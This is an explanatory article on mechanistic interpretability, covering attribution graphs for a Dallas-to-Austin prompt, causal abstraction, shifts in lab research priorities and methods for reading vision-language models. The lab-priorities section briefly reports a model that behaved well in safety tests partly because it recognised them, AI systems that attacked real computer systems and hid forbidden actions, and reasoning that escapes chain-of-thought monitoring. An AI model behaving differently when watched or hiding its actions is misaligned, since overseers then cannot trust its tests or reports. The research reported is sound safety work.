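In the expected graph for the Dallas prompt, one path runs from "Dallas" through features for Texas, another runs from "capital" through features that promote the names of capitals, and both lead to "Austin". *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) lists some of the features found on this prompt. One is active on mentions of Texas and its cities and counties. Another, labelled "say capital city", is active on small words such as "in" and "from" before a place name, and it raises the scores of Washington,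 Beijing and Canberra. Some active features have little to do with the answer, such as one for capital in the financial sense and one that raises the score of "governor".

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by intervening in that model. Suppose Gemma gives "Austin" a probability of 42 per cent, but when a researcher suppresses the group labelled "say a capital", "Texas" becomes the top answer at 45 per cent. This would be good evidence that the group helps the model to name a capital. It would also suggest that Gemma represents the state separately from the request for its capital, because the state still influences the answer after the request is suppressed. If Gemma simply associated Dallas with Austin, there would be no particular reason for "Texas" to come first.

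Some of the rise could be arithmetic, because probabilities add up to 1 and a fall in the probability of "Austin" raises the combined probability of the other tokens. If "Austin" fell to zero and the other tokens kept their relative sizes, their combined probability would rise from 58 per cent to 100. "Texas" would then need to start at 26 per cent to reach 45. If it started lower, the suppression also raised "Texas" relative to the other tokens.

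Even so, a direct path from Dallas to Austin might have supplied part of the original 42 per cent. Suppression can also push features to values they never take in ordinary use, where the model's behaviour reveals little about how it normally works. The experiment wouldn't explain how "Texas" and "capital" combine to give "Austin" and not "Houston". Machamer and colleagues call this sort of undescribed arrow a gap. The graph also doesn't explain why the heads attended to "Dallas", because the attention weights are fixed. Replacing the Texas features with California ones would be a stronger test. If the answer became "Sacramento", the model would very probably be using the state to look up the capital, at least on this prompt.

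Real interventions can give less clear results. *ADAG* (2026) reports a model's most probable answers to a similar prompt after interventions on separate clusters of features. After the intervention on a cluster labelled "state capital names", the probability of "Austin" was still 100 per cent. After the intervention on one labelled "Austin Dallas capital", it was only 2.6 per cent, but the top answer was the digit 0 at 66 per cent, and "Texas" was not among the five answers listed. So features with a relevant-sounding label may not be needed for the answer, and a fall in the right answer's probability may only mean that the intervention disrupted the model.

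### What the tools rely on

The Dallas prompt suits these methods unusually well. The table sets out the properties that each of them needs.

| Tool | What it relies on | In the Dallas example |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | One residual stream, and one vocabulary to decode it into | Any middle activation gives a score for "Texas" |
| Activation patching | Inputs that are easy to swap, and a clear target token | "Oakland" replaces "Dallas" and the other words stay the same |
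| Sparse autoencoder | Activations that are sums of a few meaningful directions | Texas and "capital" have separate features |
| Attribution graph | Good features, fixed attention weights and a clear target token | Every path leads to "Austin" |

The 300 tokens of credit-card advice have no single target token, and no obvious swap would change only the woman's circumstances. A model that also takes in pictures may lack other properties on the list.

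### Testing an explanation

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse-engineering into three steps, which are breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does and checking the descriptions. It finds gaps at every step. Neurons, heads and layers are poor units because one can serve several purposes and a single function can be spread across many. Sparse autoencoders offer better units, but they reconstruct activations imperfectly, take a lot of compute to train for large models and assume that features combine by addition. They also break up activations rather than the weights that compute them, so they reveal more of a mechanism's entities than its activities.

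Causal abstraction is an attempt to make the checking exact. The researcher writes down an algorithm that the model might follow, such as "find the city's state, then return that state's capital". An alignment map $\phi$ then translates an activation into a new list of numbers, part of which should stand for the state. To test it, the researcher translates the activations from the Dallas and Oakland runs, puts Oakland's state part into Dallas's list, and translates the result back:

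$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\text{state part of }\phi(h_{\text{Oakland}}),\ \text{rest of }\phi(h_{\text{Dallas}})\big)$$

In the algorithm, the same swap changes the answer to "Sacramento". If the model's answer also changes to "Sacramento", the test succeeds. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of successes over many such pairs.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is too easy if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, because any network then matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that the activations keep different inputs distinct and that the network can produce every possible output. For example, an untrained network with random weights still has different activations for Dallas and Oakland. A flexible enough map can compute the state from these differences, swap it, and translate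 back to an activation that happens to produce "Sacramento". The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performed.

Their experiments support this. In one task, each sentence named two people and the model had to complete it with the right name. With flexible maps, language models with random weights reached 100 per cent accuracy on the interchange test. The smallest models in the Pythia family also matched the algorithm, although they couldn't do the task.

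Most researchers restrict $\phi$ to linear functions, which avoids the problem but assumes that models encode information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some information isn't encoded that way, and they know of no principled rule for how complex a map may be. Their result makes a high score weak evidence unless the same kind of map fails on an untrained network, but it doesn't overturn the findings from simple maps. Training also seems to matter, since a perfect score required simpler maps as training went on.

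### Two laboratories change their priorities

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's turn away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now starts from a practical problem in AI safety, picks a measurable task that stands in for it and tries the simplest methods first. It changed its approach because progress on complete reverse-engineering, including its own, had been disappointing, and because of superposition across layers, self-repair and persistent reconstruction errors.

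The team's main case was sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 studying, largely by measuring how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations at a given sparsity. Nobody could say how much a somewhat smaller error mattered. The team learned more from practical tasks. It had expected classifiers built on sparse features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The features were still useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model distinguishes people and places it knows facts about from those it doesn't.

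Google DeepMind's team cites work by Anthropic as an example of a better approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved 0 per cent of the time in safety tests, but it was also good at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a contrasting pair of prompts to find a direction for this awareness, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. Misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The method did not require a complete account of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind's team adds that it is hard to verify that such an intervention removes awareness of the test without side effects.

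Another reason was the growing use of reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Patching and attribution graphs mostly explain one forward pass, the computation of a single token. In a companion article, Google DeepMind points out that a chain of thought involves thousands of passes, each followed by a random choice of token. If a model writes "wait" and then changes course, a circuit for that word explains little of what follows. One alternative is to regenerate the rest of the reasoning 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. The difference in how often the model reaches the right answer shows how much the sentence mattered.

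Anthropic made a similar change. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier described the goal as a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change partly to the difficulty of producing a complete account, but more to present needs. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read the chain of thought may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. The team has had more success with turning activations into text, as natural language autoencoders do. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni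 and colleagues (2026) introduced these in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though not as its main line of defence.

### The case for continuing

Neither laboratory has shown that complete reverse-engineering is impossible. Google DeepMind calls it one bet among several and wants to judge it by its results on practical tasks. That standard may undervalue it, because some questions need a nearly complete account. Partial tools can find a mechanism for deception, but when they find nothing, one may still exist in the part of the model they don't cover. The companion article acknowledges this limit and sets goals that don't require such certainty. Lindsey's point about unwritten reasoning weakens one of the objections, because the more of a problem a model solves within single forward passes,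 the more there is for these tools to explain.

The most optimistic argument is that networks are less tangled than researchers thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known evidence, which came from the image classifier InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable, but 99 to 100 per cent of them were after changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same. Cammarata holds that a neuron that looks jumbled has usually grown from one meaning to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

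Many individual neurons in language models may be interpretable. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. For the newer Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent have one main function, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. If this is right, researchers could study neurons directly and avoid the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders.

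Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also found neurons sparse, easy to describe and predictable. The study isn't independent support, because Cammarata co-wrote it and both works come from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Qwen3-32B has more than a million neurons, so the few per cent without an explanation still amount to tens of thousands. Even a description of every neuron would not explain how they work together, such as how "Texas" and "capital" produce "Austin" on the Dallas prompt.

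## Why do these methods work less well when a model also takes in images?

Most of a vision-language model is an ordinary language model, so researchers can run every tool from the Dallas example on it. The prompt in that example has eight words, and anyone can say what each one means and suggest a replacement. But Google's Gemma 3 receives a photograph as 256 visual tokens, none of which corresponds to a word. In *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) argues that for this and other reasons, mechanistic interpretability tools don't yet carry over to models with several modalities. Later research has overcome some of these obstacles, but others are serious.

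### Two networks with different units

A full explanation of why a model called an animal a puppy would trace the computation from the pixels through the image encoder and the projector to the language model. But the encoder was trained separately, so its features don't match those of the language model, and many studies avoid this problem by starting at the visual tokens.

A trace that begins after the image encoder leaves out part of the mechanism. Gemma 3's encoder cuts a picture into 4,096 patches and lets them exchange information before it pools them into 256 tokens, so one token can contain information from distant parts of the picture. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used the encoder's attention to estimate which regions each token drew on, and report that the resulting maps sometimes missed the relevant region. They also studied why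 the model makes a mistake on a hand with six fingers, and found that features for hands strongly activated features for the number five inside the language model. But the encoder may already have emphasised "hand" at the expense of detail, and a trace that begins after the encoder can't show whether it did.

Features learned from text also fit visual tokens poorly. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) took sparse autoencoders trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B and adapted them to a vision-language model built on it. The reconstruction error fell quickly at text positions. For visual tokens, it fell more slowly and stayed higher, and the features in early layers had to change direction considerably. The text features were still a better starting point than random ones.

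### A small change to a picture

Activation patching compares two inputs that should differ in one respect. In text, replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" roughly achieves this, but a photograph of a puppy on grass has no single part that means "puppy". Changing one image patch may leave the puppy recognisable, while changing the whole animal also changes outlines, colours and shadows. Some researchers instead added random noise to the image. Noise can hide the puppy, but it also makes the input unlike the model's training data, which is the same weakness as pushing features to unusual values.

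In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) proposed semantic image pairs, each made up of two natural photographs that differ in one labelled property. One of their datasets labels each photograph with a subject, a verb and an object, so they could pair "puppy, lying, grass" with "goat, lying, grass". Other pairs differed in the emotion on a face or the state of an object. The model had to choose between two answers, such as whether the person in the picture was happy or angry.

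For the puppy and the goat, they ran the model on the puppy photograph and saved its activations. They then ran it on the goat photograph with the same question, replaced an activation with the saved one, and measured how far this restored the original answer:

$$\text{restoration}=p_{\text{patched}}(\text{puppy})-p_{\text{goat}}(\text{puppy})$$

The researchers patched text positions, such as the word "puppy" in the question or the marker that opens the assistant's turn, because these correspond across the two runs and visual tokens might not. If the puppy is on the left of one picture and the goat is in the middle of the other, the same visual token may represent an ear in one run and grass in the other. The method therefore shows where the picture affects the processing of the text, but reveals much less about how the model processes the visual tokens. To test the text in the same way,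 the researchers kept the picture and replaced both answer options with wrong ones that had the same number of tokens.

Researchers compared image pairs with noise on LLaVA and on BLIP, an older model in which information from the picture reaches the text tokens through separate cross-attention layers. Patching the feed-forward networks had large effects in the middle layers when they used image pairs, but only the last layers stood out when they used noise. This casts doubt on some earlier results. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* describes a study of BLIP that used noise and found that the picture mainly influenced the output in late layers, which might mean that BLIP combines pictures and text late. The noise may have produced part of that pattern.

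Golovanevsky and colleagues trust the image pairs partly because the results resemble those from text-only models, where middle layers often matter most. Using that resemblance as evidence that the two kinds of model work alike would therefore be circular. The pairs are also less controlled than a swapped word, since two photographs of different animals also differ in background and lighting. The researchers argue that image encoders largely ignore such differences. They also had an image generator repaint part of a photograph, for instance turning the sand under a seated man into a chair, and the patching results were very similar. However, the generator sometimes made other changes, such as adding fingers to a hand.

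### Layers that mix picture and text

Suppose the hospital's model receives the X-ray first and the clinical note second. By the middle layers, the activation at the word "enlarged" may include information that attention has moved from the X-ray. If a researcher replaces this activation with one from another patient's run, the patch changes information from both the X-ray and the note.

A better experiment changes one input at a time, as Golovanevsky and colleagues did. But the two effects may not add up. Let $h(I,T)$ be the activation for image $I$ and text $T$, and let $I'$ and $T'$ be the replacements. The interaction between them is

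$$\Delta=h(I',T')-h(I',T)-h(I,T')+h(I,T)$$

If $\Delta$ is zero, the activation is the sum of an image part and a text part, and the researcher can swap either one. The activation can't be split this way if the model has computed whether the X-ray agrees with the note, because $\Delta$ is then nonzero.

Agarwal says that interventions on such layers can have unpredictable effects, which is also true of text-only models to some degree. "Texas" and "capital" also combine on the way to "Austin", and researchers still learn something by suppressing one of them. With pictures it is harder to vary each element separately, and the results have been inconsistent. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, one study of LLaVA concluded that layers 1 to 4 retrieve visual information and that the last visual tokens then summarise it. Another study found that blocking attention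 to the last row of visual tokens had little effect, and concluded that layers 15 to 24 extract object details.

Attention weights record how much each text token took from each visual token, but later layers may ignore that information. In *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) replaced part of the attention scores in selected layers with random noise. The accuracy of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, rose slightly on five of seven benchmarks and fell slightly on the other two. Individual answers can change while the average stays the same, so this doesn't prove that the scores never matter, but it does make them a poor explanation of why the model answers correctly. The scores still have some relation to success. The parts of the picture relevant to the question accounted for 13.1 per cent of the strong links between patches when the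 model was right and 4.2 per cent when it was wrong.

### One autoencoder or two

A researcher who wants sparse features for both text and images can train a separate autoencoder for each or a joint one for both. Agarwal argues that separate autoencoders miss interactions between text and images, while a joint autoencoder is hard to train and must carefully balance the two.

The trade-off is easiest to see in models such as CLIP, which compute a single embedding for a whole picture or caption. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, describe the embeddings of a matching picture and caption as

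$$x=\sum_i z_i\phi_i,\qquad y=\sum_i z_i\psi_i$$

where $z_i$ is how strongly concept $i$ is present, $\phi_i$ is its direction in picture embeddings and $\psi_i$ its direction in text embeddings. A feature in a joint autoencoder has only one direction. If the two directions for "puppy" differ, the autoencoder can copy both embeddings most accurately by learning two features, one that is active for pictures of puppies and one for the word. Lee and colleagues proved this for a simplified autoencoder with enough features. With too few, distinct directions have to share a feature and the copies get worse. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that standard autoencoders do tend to learn separate features for each modality, and compares them on CLIP and three similar models.

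To find out how far apart the directions are, Lee and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on photographs and their captions. For each of 65 kinds of object, they picked the image feature and the text feature that best detected it. The mean cosine distance between the two was 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees. Matched features from two autoencoders trained on the same modality were closer together, so chance differences in training don't account for the whole distance.

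Lee and colleagues recommend keeping the autoencoders separate and matching their features afterwards, according to how often they are active on the same picture–caption pairs. This gives more accurate copies and better retrieval of pictures from text. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, prefer a joint autoencoder with a penalty that encourages sharing. If $z_i$ and $w_i$ are the activities of feature $i$ for a picture and its caption, they minimise

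$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}$$

Two separate features, each with an activity of 1 in one modality, add $1+1=2$ to the sum. A shared feature with an activity of 1 in both adds only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so training favours shared features. In experiments on image–text and audio–text models, the method produced more shared features and fewer that were never active.

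Kaushik and colleagues also proved that a set of shared features always exists if matching pairs have similar embeddings, and they attribute the split partly to how autoencoders learn. The proof is limited, though, because it allows one additional feature for every pair in the data. Lee and colleagues argue that forcing features together makes the copies less accurate when the directions differ. Both options have drawbacks, but joint training is clearly possible. *Line of Sight* (2025) did it inside the language model of LLaVA-NeXT, using 1.2 million captioned images and about 32,000 features. It also notes that autoencoders trained only on text had revealed features in Claude that work across modalities, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

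### Are there circuits for pictures?

Agarwal's boldest claim is that multimodal models have no analogue of circuits. In this view, one modality influences another through many scattered paths, so researchers can't isolate a small part, patch it and learn what it does. In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic about the tools in general. They found that text methods extend to other modalities with moderate adjustments, particularly when researchers treat visual and text tokens alike. But they still considered extracting a circuit for a specific task an open problem.

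In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) extracted such circuits from three open models. They wrote five tasks in two versions, one with a picture and one with equivalent text. In the counting task, the model saw either a picture of several objects or a list such as "car flower banana", and had to say how many bananas there were. The other tasks involved arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene. Every answer was a single word.

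They estimated how much each attention head and neuron mattered by a gradient-based approximation to patching, and kept the highest-scoring ones. To test this circuit, they replaced everything outside it with activations from a prompt that had a different answer. If $d$ is the logit of the right answer minus that of the other answer, the circuit's score is

$$F=\frac{d_{\text{circuit}}-d_{\text{none}}}{d_{\text{full}}-d_{\text{none}}}$$

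Here $d_{\text{full}}$ is the value for the intact model and $d_{\text{none}}$ is the value with every component replaced. The researchers chose the smallest circuit with a score above 0.8. On average, this circuit contained 7 per cent of the components for the text version of a task and 15 per cent for the picture version.

The text and picture circuits for the same task shared only 18 per cent of their components on average. The researchers then divided each circuit by position in the prompt and swapped the corresponding parts between the two.

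| Part of the prompt | Overlap, corrected for chance | Effect of swapping the parts |
|---|---|---|
| The picture or its text equivalent | Close to zero | The circuit did no better than with random components |
| The question | 12 per cent | The circuit worked almost as well as before |
| The position where the answer begins | 38 per cent | The circuit worked almost as well as before |

So the models used mostly different components to process the same question in the two versions, but those components did much the same job. When the models processed the picture, both the components and their function differed.

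Nikankin and colleagues also found that visual tokens came to resemble the corresponding text tokens only in late layers, after much of their information had moved to other positions. They therefore saved the late activations of the visual tokens, inserted them into an earlier layer and ran the model again. Accuracy on the picture tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32 per cent of the gap between pictures and text. They had searched for the pair of layers that worked best, which makes the gain look larger. But the same treatment helped the text versions less in about 79 per cent of cases, so extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

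Other evidence comes from function vectors, which summarise a task in one list of numbers. Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, gave two models four example pictures, each with a pair of objects in the same relation, such as one above the other. The models then had to name the object in that relation to a given object in a new picture. To find the heads responsible, the researchers scrambled the relation by changing the object names in the examples. They then restored one head's average activation from the intact examples and measured how much more probable the right answer became. The function vector for a relation is the sum of the average activations $\bar{a}_j$ of the ten most influential heads:

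$$v=\sum_{j\in\text{top 10}}\bar{a}_j$$

They added this vector to an activation when the model was given a new picture and no examples. On pictures with unfamiliar objects, Qwen3-VL was right 21.3 per cent of the time with four examples and 23.3 per cent with the vector instead. Training the vector on 1,000 pictures, with the model unchanged, raised accuracy to 72.2 per cent. The same steps raised the accuracy of OpenFlamingo, an older model, only from 9.4 to 11 and then 13.6 per cent. Weighted mixtures of the vectors for above, below, left and right raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on diagonal relations such as "above left" to 45.1 per cent, compared with 28.7 per cent with four examples.

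The original vector did only slightly better than the examples, so it is modest evidence that ten heads carry a visual relation. The trained vector shows that adding one direction can make the model use information it already has about the picture, but the training may have put the relation into the vector. Because the researchers changed the words in the examples and not the pictures, the experiment shows little about how a model uses visual tokens to work out that one object is above another.

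Yang and colleagues traced the path from the visual tokens more directly. They built attribution graphs for Gemma 3 with the text "This is the planet" and a picture of either Mars or Earth. In the Mars run, they suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated those for Earth, and the later features and the output changed to Earth. This resembles the proposed test of replacing Texas features with California ones, and is good evidence that the features have the effects shown in the graph. However, they ran all their interventions on a copy of the model in which transcoders replaced the feed-forward networks, so the result may not hold exactly for the original.

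*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) used transcoders on the same Gemma model to find the ten image patches that mattered most for a word in a caption. In its examples, removing these patches lowered the word's probability more than removing patches chosen with sparse autoencoders. When the researchers asked the model questions such as "What is the capital of France?" alongside an unrelated picture, the graphs showed almost no connection between the picture and the answer, as they should. The graphs were less useful for detecting answers that described things not in the picture. A detector based on their shape scored 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, on only 150 answers. *DifFRACT* (2026) has adapted circuit tracing to the image generator FLUX.1.

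Agarwal's claim, taken literally, is now wrong, because researchers have found circuits in vision-language models and changed the models' outputs by intervening on those circuits. But a circuit containing 15 per cent of a model's components is hardly small, and a list of components leaves out most of what Machamer and colleagues would call activities. The detailed graphs come from a few chosen examples in one small model.

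### The modality gap and convergence

Researchers disagree about whether models represent pictures and text in the same way, and several of these findings are relevant to that question. In models such as CLIP, picture and text embeddings occupy separate regions of their shared space, which is called the modality gap. CLIP's training only requires a picture to be closer to its own caption than to other captions, so all captions can still lie some distance from all pictures.

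According to the rival Platonic representation hypothesis, models converge on similar representations as they improve, whatever modality they learn from. Photographs and sentences describe the same world, so a good model of either should represent many of the same objects and relations. The hypothesis is mainly about which things models represent as similar. For example, if a model trained on pictures places puppies nearer to wolves than to cars, a model trained on text should too.

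The two claims can both be true. Suppose every picture embedding is a rotated and shifted copy of the matching caption's embedding, $x_i=Ry_i+c$, where $R$ is a rotation and $c$ a fixed shift. Then

$$\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert=\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert$$

The distances between pictures are the same as the distances between their captions, although pictures and captions lie in different places and the same concept has a different direction in each modality. The 61-degree angle that Lee and colleagues measured is therefore strong evidence against one shared direction per concept, but not against a shared structure.

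Evidence for convergence is strongest in the late layers of vision-language models. In Gemma 3, which has 34 layers, Yang and colleagues found features that combined visual and semantic concepts only from about layer 20 onward. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* likewise found that image features lined up with the original text features only in later layers. Even in the late layers, some Gemma 3 features still reflected purely visual similarity. For example, sea otters, seals and beavers activated the same features despite being different kinds of animal.

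This late convergence supports the general hypothesis less than it may seem to, because a vision-language model is trained to turn pictures into words, and that training could itself make visual tokens more like text as they approach the output. A stronger test would be whether models trained separately, one on pictures and one on text, also converge. Late convergence also means that tools designed for text, including the logit lens, should work better on visual tokens in late layers than in early ones, where most of the modality-specific processing happens.

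### Which obstacles are only engineering?

Some of the difficulties come mainly from heavy computation and limited tools. Yang and colleagues needed about 60 hours on eight high-end processors to train their transcoders. An attribution graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on one processor, and working out what activates the roughly 1,000 features in a graph took another 20 processor-hours. People then grouped the features by hand. More efficient training and automatic labelling would help, as would better image editing, which could produce pairs of photographs that differ only in the animal. Extending the graphs back through the image encoder also looks like a technical problem, though a large one.

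Even with better image editing, a researcher would still have to choose what to replace the puppy with. It could be a goat, an older dog or an empty patch of grass, and each comparison would address a different why-question in van Fraassen's sense. The replacement for "Dallas" also had to be chosen, but the question about capitals limited the options to other cities. A request to describe a photograph leaves many more alternatives open.

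Whether "puppy" is one feature or two also depends partly on what the explanation is for. Explaining why a caption matches a photograph requires the link between the image direction and the text direction, but someone who wants to change how a model processes photographs without affecting how it processes text needs to keep the two directions separate. This fits the view of Williams and colleagues that the right way to divide a network depends on the purpose.

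The interaction $\Delta$ raises the hardest problem. If the model bases its diagnosis on a disagreement between the X-ray and the note, even a perfect record of its computation doesn't determine how much credit each should get. Researchers first have to decide what a joint explanation should report, and Agarwal proposes criteria for that.

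## Can what a model holds about an image be read out in words?

A researcher who wants to measure how much an X-ray and a note each contributed to a model's diagnosis first needs to know what the model took from the X-ray. The most convenient answer would be a few words for each patch of the image. Several methods now produce such words, but interpreting them is harder than obtaining them.

### Why a visual token has no word of its own

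Every text token has an entry in the model's embedding table, so a researcher who has the embedding of "clocks" can look up the word. A visual token has no entry because the image encoder and projector compute it from an image patch, and it can be any list of numbers of the right length. Training adjusts the projector so that the model writes the right text for an image, which doesn't require a visual token to lie close to the embedding of any word.

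A researcher can ask which words a visual token's activation most resembles. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, describe the existing methods for doing this as one procedure that starts from the token's activation $h$ at some layer and a set of candidate descriptions, each with its own vector $r_j$.

1. Score every candidate by its similarity to the activation, $s_j=f(h,r_j)$.
2. Take the $k$ candidates with the highest scores.
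3. Return their descriptions.

The methods differ in their candidates and in how they measure similarity. None needs a second model trained to describe activations in prose.

| Method | Candidates | Vectors | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | Tokens in the vocabulary | The model's embedding table | Cosine |
| Logit lens | Tokens in the vocabulary | The unembedding matrix | Inner product |
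| LatentLens | Words in about 3 million phrases | Activations of those words at eight layers | Cosine |

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, not their length, which helps because visual token vectors are often 10 to 100 times as long as text token vectors.

### Single words from the vocabulary

In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared visual tokens with input embeddings. In early and middle layers, the right name for an object appeared among the five closest words more often than with the logit lens. One patch could also match several words, for its object, its colour and any printed text. But many patches matched only fragments such as "igh" and "jav", and the visual tokens for these patches were almost the same whatever the picture showed. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent of visual tokens carry nothing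 specific to the image, so no method should be expected to find a meaningful word for every patch.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, made the first close study of the logit lens on visual tokens. They applied it to LLaVA 1.5 with 170 photographs, each containing a large object. In the best layer for each photograph, which was usually late (around the 26th of 33), the lens decoded 23.7 per cent of the object's patches as the name of its category. The test was strict, because the lens often produced something more specific than the category, such as "diam" (for diamond) on a patterned sweater. It was surprising that the lens worked at all, since nobody had trained the model to predict the next token at visual token positions.

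The logit lens is biased, however, towards words that might come next. When Krojer and colleagues gave a model a picture of the printed word "couch", the lens returned "potato", which often follows it. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) describes a related problem in late layers, where the lens returned commas, "a" and "in" for image patches. After the researchers removed a direction associated with text in general, it returned "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". These are selected examples, but they show that a meaningless readout can come from the lens rather than the token.

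### Words in context

LatentLens compares a visual token with words as they occur in phrases. Krojer and colleagues ran short descriptions of parts of photographs, from a collection called Visual Genome, through the language model. They stored the activations of the words, keeping at most 20 for each vocabulary token at each layer. In the description "stone tower with gold clocks", attention can have moved information about the tower, the stone and the gold to the position of "clocks" by the middle layers. The stored activation therefore differs from that of "clocks" in a phrase about a shop.

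Suppose the visual token comes from a patch of a clock tower. LatentLens compares its activation with all the stored activations and returns the phrases that produced the five best matches, with the matching word marked. If the best match is "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks", the reader learns about a setting and a material as well as an object. The match may come from a different layer than the visual token.

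The extra detail can be wrong because the match is to the whole activation, and nobody has checked "gold" separately. Krojer and colleagues examined 50 matches whose marked word was already acceptable. The words before it improved the description in 64 per cent of cases, made no difference in 28 per cent and were misleading in 8 per cent.

### How many visual tokens can a reader name?

Krojer and colleagues tested the methods on 15 vision-language models. They built nine by pairing each of three language models with each of three image encoders and training only the projector. The other six were finished models, the largest with 72 billion weights.

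GPT-5 judged each token from a picture with a box around the patch and its immediate neighbours, and from the five words a method had returned. It counted the token as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, expressed a related idea or named something elsewhere in the picture. Its input left out the full phrases from LatentLens because including them had made its verdicts less consistent.

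The researchers also labelled 1,020 cases themselves, and the judge agreed with them on 84.4 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The kappa was 0.68, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 51 per cent agreement. A kappa of 0.68 is good enough to establish large differences between methods, but not to rank models a few points apart.

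Averaged over all models and layers, LatentLens made 68 per cent of visual tokens interpretable, compared with 32 per cent for input embeddings and 24 per cent for the logit lens. A token counted as interpretable if even one word in five was loosely related. This generous standard explains only a small part of the result, because LatentLens scored just 12 per cent when Krojer and colleagues stopped training a projector after 100 steps. Most of the accepted words in the full study named something visible in the patch.

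One of the three encoders, DINOv2, had learned from pictures without any text, yet its tokens were about as easy to name as those of the encoders trained with captions. This fits the hypothesis that models of pictures and models of text converge on similar structures. However, the projector had learned from captions. When the researchers trained one to help answer only whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture, the share of interpretable tokens fell by 34 percentage points. Retraining a projector from a different random start also changed about half of a token's five closest words, although the new words had similar meanings.

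### Early visual tokens resemble middle-layer text

LatentLens also shows which layer's text activations a visual token most resembles. Visual tokens that had just entered the language model usually matched text activations from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, which Krojer and colleagues call the Mid-Layer Leap. Text tokens pick up context only as they pass through the language model's layers, but visual tokens already have context from the image encoder, so they enter in a state more like that of a partly processed word.

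Visual tokens change more slowly across layers than text tokens, which supports this explanation. In the nine models with a frozen language model, visual tokens often still had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their original values in the middle layers. For text tokens, the similarity was often below 0.4 by layer 4. Fan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion because the lengths of visual tokens matched those of middle-layer activations. They also found that feeding visual tokens directly into the middle layers was sufficient.

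These results complicate the evidence that pictures and text converge only in late layers. An early visual token may look unlike text partly because researchers compared it with text from the wrong layer, or with words without context.

### The November 2026 correction

In the original results, LatentLens did poorly in some layers of three finished models: Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The two larger models averaged 33 to 35 per cent. A reader could reasonably have concluded that their visual tokens were harder to express in words.

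In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues reported that the comparison was at fault. A few stored text activations, called hubs, were the nearest match for most visual tokens regardless of the picture. This can happen when all visual tokens have unusually large values in the same few dimensions, because any text activation that shares those values then scores highly against all of them.

The correction rescales each dimension $d$ by its mean $\mu_d$ and standard deviation $\sigma_d$, calculated separately for visual tokens and for text:

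$$z_d=\frac{h_d-\mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

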